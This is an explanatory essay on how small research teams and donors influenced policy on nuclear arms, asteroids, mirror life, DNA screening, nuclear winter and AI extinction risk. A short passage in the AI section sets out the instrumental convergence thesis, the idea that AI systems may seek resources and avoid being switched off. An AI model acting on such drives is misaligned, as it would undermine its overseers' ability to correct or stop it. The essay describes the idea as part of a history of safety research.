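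Kutchesfahani also credits the Soviet visitors with turning the debate from humanitarian aid to national security. Soskis doubts this, since much of the American research already made the security argument. Both had to rely heavily on the memories of participants, most of whom had a reason to remember the episode as a success for experts. The Carnegie Corporation's *Backgrounder* on its own grants goes furthest, presenting the law as a result of the report. Soskis quotes a more careful casebook on foundations, which calls a straight line from the grants to the law a gross oversimplification.

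Soskis could not establish whether the Harvard team would have done the study anyway with university money. If it would have, the foundations' main contribution was to introduce the experts to the senators. The foundations kept doing this after the law passed. In March 1992 Carnegie subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine for four senators, together with Carter, Perry and Hamburg. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to approve some of what it had refused the previous November, including defence conversion and housing for former Soviet officers.

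### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Five years earlier, a much smaller sum had paid to put American scientists beside the main Soviet nuclear test site. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water had left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. American opponents of a complete ban argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by setting off bombs in huge caverns, which would muffle the shock. Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan declined.

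Several people then had similar ideas for monitoring nuclear tests. A group of parliamentarians asked Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, to design a monitoring system. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, suggested a private laboratory to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental charity, was working on his own plan for stations around both countries' test sites. This history comes from *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part in these exchanges. Since others had similar ideas, someone else might have acted if Cochran had not.

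The NRDC's advantage was that it could act within weeks. Cochran presented his plan in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and six days later the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that gave it about a month to get started. Cochran (1987) recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in little more than a week. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments, and the first station opened on 9 July.

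The project may have survived because it moved quickly. Accounts differ on how much approval Velikhov had when he signed, but von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) report in their tribute to him, *An appreciation*, that the plan met strong opposition when the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed it. By July the Americans were already taking measurements. The Soviet leadership also had its own uses for the project and told its propaganda department to publicise it.

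Only two NRDC staff members directed the project, although the organisation was not tiny and the project was the largest in its history. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, thanked MacArthur, Carnegie, four smaller foundations and an anonymous donor for most of the American share. One of the four was the Ploughshares Fund, which a group of friends had started in a San Francisco living room in 1981. Its founder raised $100,000 in the first year, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, and one of its early grants helped NRDC scientists travel to Moscow. Ploughshares was the closest to a small donor in this case, and its early grant was useful, but nearly all the money for the stations must have come from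 others.

### What the stations showed

To verify a limit on tests, seismologists have to estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the earth. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the basic equation:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the recorded magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests of known size. The correction allows for differences in rock. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the wave, so an explosion there looks smaller from a distance than an equal one in Kazakhstan. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada-based formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. Because the formula is logarithmic, the same bias multiplies every estimate by the same factor, in this case 3.75. If the Soviet site had the same bias as Alaska, a 40-kiloton test there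 would have looked like 150 kilotons, the limit both countries had promised to observe.

American officials used a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 the government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The NRDC's stations in Kazakhstan helped to fix this by recording American tests in Nevada, which produced the first unclassified data on how seismic waves weakened between the two test areas. Cochran reported that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

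Scientists also used the stations to test the argument about caverns. In September 1987 Soviet and American scientists set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons, chosen to resemble a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavern. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the stations picked up strong signals, and that Archambeau calculated that instruments could detect such a test from well over 1,000 kilometres away. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived about a minute before those from one of the explosions. The explosion's higher frequencies made the two easy to tell apart, which sceptics had doubted was possible.

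Three stations were too few to monitor a country the size of the Soviet Union. One estimate that Cochran cited put the number needed at 25 inside the country and 15 outside. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments around each test, and at first the stations were not operating about half the time. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in the United States unless they first watched an American test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. The project showed that in-country monitoring was technically and politically possible, but it did not amount to a verification system.

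### From the stations to a test ban

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests, provided that the Soviet Union didn't test either. Even supporters of a ban had thought the measure had no chance of passing. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, had helped write it. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, he remembers setting up a display about the stations in the lobby that members walked through on their way to vote.

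The stations were probably one reason the measure passed, because they countered the familiar objection that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring on its soil. But a mass movement had also been campaigning for a nuclear freeze since the early 1980s, and Paine had written the measure to bind both sides, which made it harder to attack as unilateral disarmament. The House still dropped it in negotiations with the Senate that October.

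Congress took another six years to stop American testing, with a law that also set the government on course for a complete ban. During that time, two Soviet tests in 1989 leaked radioactive material and set off a protest movement in Kazakhstan, the test site there closed, the Soviet Union collapsed, and France suspended its tests. Any of these events may have mattered more than the three stations. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it, but since 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested a weapon.

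van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle. Several American administrations wanted to keep testing, and they used doubts about verification as a reason. If so, the NRDC took away an excuse, which was worth doing, but it could not change what those administrations wanted. Physics Today was cautious even in 1987, and wrote only that the project may have contributed to new talks on testing. The two governments agreed to those talks that September and then ran official joint experiments in 1988. Paine regards the experiments as an attempt to take control of the subject away from private scientists and to delay a ban. They did not go entirely to plan. The American method, which measures the shock wave with a cable beside the bomb, put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet seismologists made it 140.

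Many of the same people kept meeting. The contacts behind the project had already brought Soviet scientists to a Senate forum on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Those contacts later led to a series of workshops on what to do with surplus warheads. At one of these, in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed to Mikhailov that Russia dilute the highly enriched uranium from its warheads and sell it to American power stations as fuel. Other scientists knew this was technically possible, but Paine credits Neff, who had written a book about uranium markets, with working out how to sell so much uranium without ruining the trade for everyone else.

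The two governments adopted the plan. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium, the contents of about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. But Neff needed officials in both governments to take up the idea, and buyers who wanted the fuel.

### The search for large asteroids

Astronomers who study asteroids had a simpler case to make, because nobody wants an asteroid to hit Earth. There were very few of them, and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, used to say that fewer people were looking for dangerous asteroids than worked at a single McDonald's. Eugene Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin began searching with a small telescope on Palomar Mountain in California in 1973, and Tom Gehrels and Robert McMillan started another survey, Spacewatch, at the University of Arizona in 1980. That same year, a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had wiped out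 the dinosaurs.

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed about 700,000 kilometres from the Earth, and nobody noticed until afterwards. The professional society of American aerospace engineers urged the government to act, and the House told NASA to study the problem. Morrison chaired a workshop of about two dozen people, whose report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in January 1992. It proposed six new telescopes to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size at which an impact could ruin harvests around the world. The telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, or about $300 million over the planned 25 years.

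Little money followed until July 1994, when pieces of a comet that Shoemaker had helped discover struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as Earth. Congress asked for a plan to find the large asteroids within ten years, and in 1998 NASA adopted the 90 percent target. The comet probably persuaded politicians more than the report did, but the astronomers already had a written target and method, much as Carter had a study ready when Nunn needed one.

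The search cost far less than the workshop had expected. NASA never built the six telescopes. Instead, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted sensitive new detectors to Air Force telescopes designed for tracking satellites, and other teams upgraded existing instruments. NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search for most of the 2000s, so the main effort probably cost around $50 million, not counting equipment the Air Force had already paid for. In 2011 scientists working with a NASA space telescope estimated that there were about 980 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and that astronomers had found 93 percent of them. None of those found was on course to hit the Earth in the coming century.

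If an asteroid of that size strikes about once in 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in any century is about 1 in 5,000. Since 93 percent of these asteroids have been found and are known to be safe, the chance that an undiscovered one will strike this century is about 1 in 70,000. The survey lowered the estimate of the danger but did not change any asteroid's path. It would have been much more valuable if it had found an asteroid on course to hit Earth, because people would then have had decades to prepare.

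Astronomers have found a much lower share of smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until the end of 2020 to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. NASA missed the deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found less than half of an estimated 25,000. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to look for them, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

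The B612 Foundation, started by scientists and former astronauts, announced in 2012 that it would raise about $450 million from donors for an asteroid-hunting telescope called Sentinel. It fell far short of that goal, and in 2015 NASA ended its agreement to help. Private money has done better as part of a larger public project. In 2008 the software developer Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates together gave $30 million for the mirrors and early development of what became the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which will find many asteroids during a general survey of the sky. The American government paid for most of the observatory.

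### Why governments took over quickly or slowly

| Case | What the small group supplied | Who paid for its early work | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar | A study, a briefing and help with drafting | Carnegie and MacArthur, through years of grants | The United States spent more than $15 billion by 2016 |
| Seismic monitoring | Three stations beside the Soviet test site | Foundations and individuals, at $2.4 million in the first year | Official joint experiments, then a test ban treaty ten years later |
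| Spaceguard | A target and a search plan | Mostly NASA and universities | NASA spent about $4 million a year, and later far more on smaller asteroids |

A 1989 article in Physics Today compared independent scientists to scouts, who map technical ground that an army of government experts can occupy once it has permission to advance. The comparison fits all three cases, but permission took much longer in some than in others. Nunn and Lugar already wanted a law but lacked the details, so the experts' work became policy in under a month. NASA and Congress had no objection to finding asteroids, but they needed an inexpensive plan and a scare. The seismologists answered a technical question within about a year, but the people who could stop American tests did not want to, even after a successful experiment in Kazakhstan.

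It therefore helps a small donor to know why a government has not acted. A study or trial may be enough if officials don't know what to do. But if they know and don't want to do it, even excellent evidence may not change policy until there is an election, an accident or the end of an empire. Funding the work can still make sense in that case, but the donor should expect to keep paying for years.

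## What have small teams achieved on biological risks and food supply after a catastrophe?

In December 2024, 38 scientists called on others not to create mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Two of them had won Nobel Prizes, and several had once hoped to create it themselves. A few people at one grantmaker and one university laboratory had raised the concern with them.

### What mirror life is

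Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so such a bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

On its own, a mirror bacterium would work just like the ordinary one it copied, but Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that its interactions with other organisms could be dangerous. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit certain molecular shapes, and many of those receptors would not fit a mirror bacterium. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body start making antibodies. Experiments show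 that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed their host, which could be a person, a cow or possibly a wheat plant.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

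This is a chain of inferences, and nobody can test all of it without making the organism. Critics point out that sugar chains called glycans already exist in both forms, even on ordinary germs, and that the immune system recognises both.

### How the concern spread

The first warning came in 1992, when chemists at Purdue University responded to the first synthetic mirror protein by writing that anyone trying to make life should "consider these matters in detail before getting started", according to workshop slides in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025). *Wired* raised the danger again in 2010, but no thorough study followed.

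Most of the following account comes from Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. They chose mirror bacteria as one of the most exciting ideas. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared a grant from the agency that year for early work towards mirror cells.

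Open Philanthropy began compiling research on catastrophic biological risks around 2016, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner near Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning.

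Relman didn't find one, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. He then worked with the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, Adamala and others to look for a convincing argument that mirror life would be safe. Through late 2023 and early 2024 this became a formal exercise, in which the organisers asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Szostak co-chaired the group, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, also visited Glass, who said he felt ill as he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead.

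The group wrote the *Science* article and a 299-page technical report in the second half of 2024. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments so that nobody would be surprised. The effort took almost three years from the dinner and more than five from Esvelt's first grant.

The Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, records in *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* that it made a grant for the scientists' discussions. The Venter Institute states in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that neither it nor its staff received money for this research, so some of the scientists in effect donated their time. Open Philanthropy was a large funder, but here it mainly supplied an early grant, a staff scientist and the patience to pursue an odd question.

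The 32 years between the Purdue letter and the *Science* article suggest that after the danger was noticed, somebody still had to be paid to follow it up across several disciplines. But experts also had more reason to listen in 2022 than in 1992. Relman says the argument was almost purely theoretical 20 years ago, and chemists have since made mirror versions of some of the enzymes that copy genetic material. Somebody else would probably have raised the alarm as the technology advanced, but by then more laboratories might have committed their funding and careers to building mirror cells, and they would have been harder to persuade.

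### What has changed since the warning

The clearest change in practice is among funders. Adamala and colleagues asked them not to fund work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and Sloan and other large science philanthropies have announced that they won't. As recently as 2019, American, European and Chinese public money supported mirror-life projects. As of July 2026, Ireland (2026) knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But nobody was close to building one in 2024 either, when most estimates put the first mirror bacterium 10 to 30 years away, so few researchers had to give up work they had already begun.

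Official bodies have mostly issued statements. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to set "red lines" well before the technology is ready. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report their own news, lists a World Health Organization explainer and a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and a Chinese arms-control association. It also lists a report in which the British government promises to work towards identifying and reducing the risk. The British promise comes closest to government policy, but none of these documents makes it illegal to build a mirror bacterium.

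Many of the meetings also shared a sponsor, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Members of the original group helped to found this non-profit, which has money from Coefficient Giving, Sloan and others. It requested and sponsored the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) notes that the fund and a grant from the US National Institutes of Health helped to pay for a meeting of more than 125 people. The fund also provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and a senior Chinese scientist. Such people can reach their own conclusions, but because of the shared sponsor, these three efforts should not count as independent signs of alarm. A better sign is the Ethics Advice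 Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, written in October 2026 by advisers to the European Commission, which concludes that stopping points should be discussed now.

James Smith, who directs the Dialogues Fund, said in late 2025 that fewer than ten people worked full-time on the risks of mirror life. He said so few people could get so far because no industry is pushing for mirror life, which offers little benefit beyond academic interest. Small mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can already produce them without a mirror cell.

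Some scientists think the group has gone too far. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, put mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussions to continue. Esvelt replies that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the central hypothesis.

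Researchers disagree about where work toward mirror cells should stop. Adamala would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build one because it might make medical proteins more efficiently than chemists can. The *Science* article recommended no new limits on most mirror chemistry, but it called on governments and others to stop anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins. It also suggested considering new laws and a system for monitoring who buys the building blocks and short strands of mirror DNA. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which one adviser preferred a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework. A rule against mirror ribosomes would be the first to deprive a working laboratory of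 something valuable, so it would test the group's influence much more than a promise not to build mirror cells.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make it to a given sequence and mail it to them. A careful company first compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real researcher with a plausible use for it. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order. Screening costs money and delays some harmless orders, so companies that do it can lose business to those that don't.

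Several large gene-synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009, before today's small non-profits existed, and agreed on a common screening procedure. The American government issued voluntary guidance the next year. The non-profits have tried to make screening cheaper and harder to evade. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers a free service that uses encryption to keep customers' orders private. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI launched in Geneva in 2024, gives away screening software and works on standards. SecureBio, an American group that Esvelt helped to found, studies screening, early detection of pandemics and the biological risks of AI.

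Small teams have also shown where the voluntary system fails. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues at MIT reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. Thirty-six of the companies shipped them. Assembling the fragments into a virus would take skill, but the test gave officials a failure rate to debate, which a policy paper could not have done.

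In the United States, the main DNA screening requirement now applies to federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* judges the government's new system workable for that research, but only Congress can extend it to everyone else. A privately funded start-up can therefore still buy DNA from a company that does not screen, although separate laws restrict who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread if foreign companies had to meet them to sell in the United States.

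Hopkins attributes the political momentum to agreement between the parties on national security, support from industry and a number of biosecurity incidents. Small non-profits hardly feature in that explanation, though they may have made the rules easier to write and follow. In 2026 fellows at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories included DNA companies and the heads of major AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. DNA companies that already screen have good reason to want a law, because it would make their competitors bear the same cost.

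Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that has supported IBBIS, published its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to have difficulty finding out which companies might let an order through. This matters because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, so screening by 80 percent of companies does not remove 80 percent of the risk.

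### Nuclear winter

Research on nuclear winter also began with a few people. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in the journal *Ambio* that fires after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could cool land areas to between −15 and −25 °C. Their paper appeared in *Science* in December 1983 and became known as TTAPS, after their initials.

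The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the research gave no reason to change its strategy. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models gave a much milder result, closer to autumn than winter. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus for him to act. His testimony is valuable, but he gave it years later and had many other reasons to want fewer weapons.

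The dispute is mostly about soot, the black carbon in smoke. Researchers estimate how much reaches the upper atmosphere by multiplying several quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of soot that rises high enough to escape the rain

The soot estimate is the product of five terms, so errors in them compound. If each term is 50 percent too high, the estimate is about 7.6 times the true value.

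From the mid-2000s, Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and a few colleagues repeated the work with modern climate models. Open Philanthropy later gave about $3 million for this research. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 2 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had simulated an India–Pakistan war in 2018 and found that far less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel on the ground.

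Governments have responded by asking for more study. Congress commissioned a National Academies report, published in 2025, which stressed the uncertainty at every step from the detonations to the effects on harvests. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. Neither effort has led to changes in nuclear target lists or grain reserves.

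### Feeding people without sunlight

David Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer, asked what people could eat if harvests failed. He and Joshua Pearce published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* in 2014, and in 2017 he founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). The small team has typically worked with roughly $1 million a year, much of it from Jaan Tallinn. Its researchers study foods that need little or no sunlight, such as sugar from wood and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They also study how farmers could keep growing food if a solar storm or cyberattack shut down electricity, and with it the supply of fertiliser and fuel.

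One of ALLFED's most specific results concerns seaweed. In a 2024 paper in *Earth's Future*, Florian Jehn and colleagues combined a growth model for one red seaweed with climate simulations of nuclear winter. They found that the seaweed would still grow in tropical oceans, and that within about 9 to 14 months farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand. Its iodine would make that much unsafe for people to eat, so much of it would become animal feed and fuel. The main limit was how fast workers could build the farms, which depends on rope, boats and international cooperation. All of these would be scarcer after a nuclear war than the model assumes.

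ALLFED's researchers also make strong claims about cost-effectiveness. In 2016 Denkenberger and Pearce assumed a 1 percent chance each year of losing a tenth of the world's food production, which they expected would kill about 500 million people, for an average of 5 million expected deaths a year. They calculated that planning, research and development for alternative foods would save lives for at most $400 each, while good global health charities need several thousand dollars. In 2022 Denkenberger and others estimated a probability of about 99 percent that an additional dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety.

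These figures depend heavily on guesses. If the chance of such a disaster is ten times lower than assumed, and plans on paper are ten times less useful, the cost per life saved rises from $400 to $40,000. The plans may well prove less useful than hoped, because governments have banned food exports in far milder crises. The 2022 comparison relied partly on a survey of researchers and partly on the judgement of one of its authors, and ALLFED stood to gain from the result. The comparison also warned that uncertainty about the model itself should greatly reduce confidence in the result. The work may still be a good use of money, because hardly anyone else was doing it and even $40,000 per life saved would compare well with much of what rich governments spend on safety.

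ALLFED has had much less success influencing governments than publishing in journals. In 2023 it helped a Spanish-speaking research group, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, draft a food strategy for Argentina, a major grain exporter that might still be able to farm in a nuclear winter. The proposal came from outside the government, and there is little public sign that any country has changed its reserves, factories or emergency plans because of ALLFED's research. The research, like Carter's study of the Soviet arsenal, could become useful very quickly if officials suddenly needed a plan, but Carter had the advantage of already knowing the senators.

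## How did a few researchers and donors put extinction risk from AI on the public agenda?

ALLFED is still looking for a government that will act on its research. People who feared that AI could cause human extinction were in the same position for about twenty years. In 2023 heads of government began to discuss that fear in public, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI systems.

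The idea was older than the organisations that promoted it. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough for them to control. As with mirror life, someone had noticed the danger early, but hardly anyone worked on how to control such a machine for the next 35 years, and nobody was responsible for doing so.

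### Two institutes and their donors

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with initial funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's original purpose as speeding up AI development. But Yudkowsky came to think that a system more capable than people might destroy them, and by 2005 MIRI was working on how to prevent that. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a donor between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

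MIRI's *Top Contributors* shows that by April 2026 Thiel's foundation had given $1,627,000 and Jaan Tallinn had given $1,631,447, not counting grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Spread over ten years, either sum comes to about $163,000 a year, so both men, though very rich, were small donors to MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI nearly five times as much as the two combined, but made its first grant in 2016, when MIRI's main ideas were already in print.

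The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, had just given the university more than £70 million, and a small part of that paid for a few researchers for three years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats an FHI story that Bostrom happened to sit next to Martin at a dinner for big donors.

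Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that, up to 2016, the institute received about £2.5 million from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin and £0.76 million from private donors. This comes to roughly £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year, excluding research grants such as European Union money for a project on human enhancement. At first Bostrom had only three paid researchers, who sometimes had to work on less relevant topics because funders would pay for them.

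The two institutes developed much of the vocabulary that AI-safety researchers still use. Bostrom used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. If both theses are true, developers can't assume that a very capable system will be safe unless they have designed it to be. The second thesis draws heavily on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who described these "basic AI drives" in 2008. Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, later argued that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services with no overall goal, which would avoid much of the problem.

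The institutes also brought people who worried about AI together with people who were building it. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at its first conference on AI in 2011. (Yudkowsky had also introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became their first investor, so the same network helped to start the race it feared.)

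### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator and would soon co-found OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

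The book's effect is hard to separate from its timing. Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists had published a similar warning in *The Independent* two months earlier. AI had also improved quickly since 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images. A book on the same theme in 2004 would probably have sold far fewer copies. Bostrom could publish in 2014 because Martin and a few others had funded the work before there was much demand for it.

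FHI's success attracted more money than it could spend. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, about three times what its main early sources had provided in eleven years. Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the institute, froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of the grant remained unspent. FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy, and complained that they once had to read and write 308 emails to get access to a small grant. Ough also found former staff who thought FHI had been needlessly uncooperative and that Bostrom had neglected its relationship with the university. Oxford let the last contracts lapse, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. By then its largest team, which worked on AI policy, had already left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

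### The 2015 grants

The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. It had no paid staff when it held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Afterwards it published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it. Russell, Tegmark and the Future of Humanity Institute's Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to Dewey's institute. The letter did not mention extinction, which probably helped it attract research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

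Musk, who had attended the conference, gave FLI $10 million, more than the whole field's estimated spending in 2017. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying that he agreed with the leading researchers who thought safety mattered. FLI had an interest in crediting its own letter, and Musk had already been recommending Bostrom's book, but a letter from mainstream scientists must have made the gift easier to justify.

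Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and 37 won funding. FLI announced about $7 million in awards, although its later records give $6.5 million. Musk's share was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The largest grant was $1.5 million, as Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported, but many projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than the usual cost of one graduate student. FHI's researchers got $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. Dewey had also helped to run the competition, an obvious conflict of interest, though a panel of reviewers made the decisions.

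One of the smaller grants may have had an unusually large effect. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts got $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the money to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2022, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, and about half of those who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Newspapers around the world reported that figure in 2023, often without mentioning that only about 17 percent of the researchers invited had replied. The project had other funders by then, but it might not have lasted that long without the early grants.

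Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the round after about a year and a half. By then FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. But eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway, and the same may be true of some of the six policy projects. Up to 14 of the 37 grants may therefore have made little difference.

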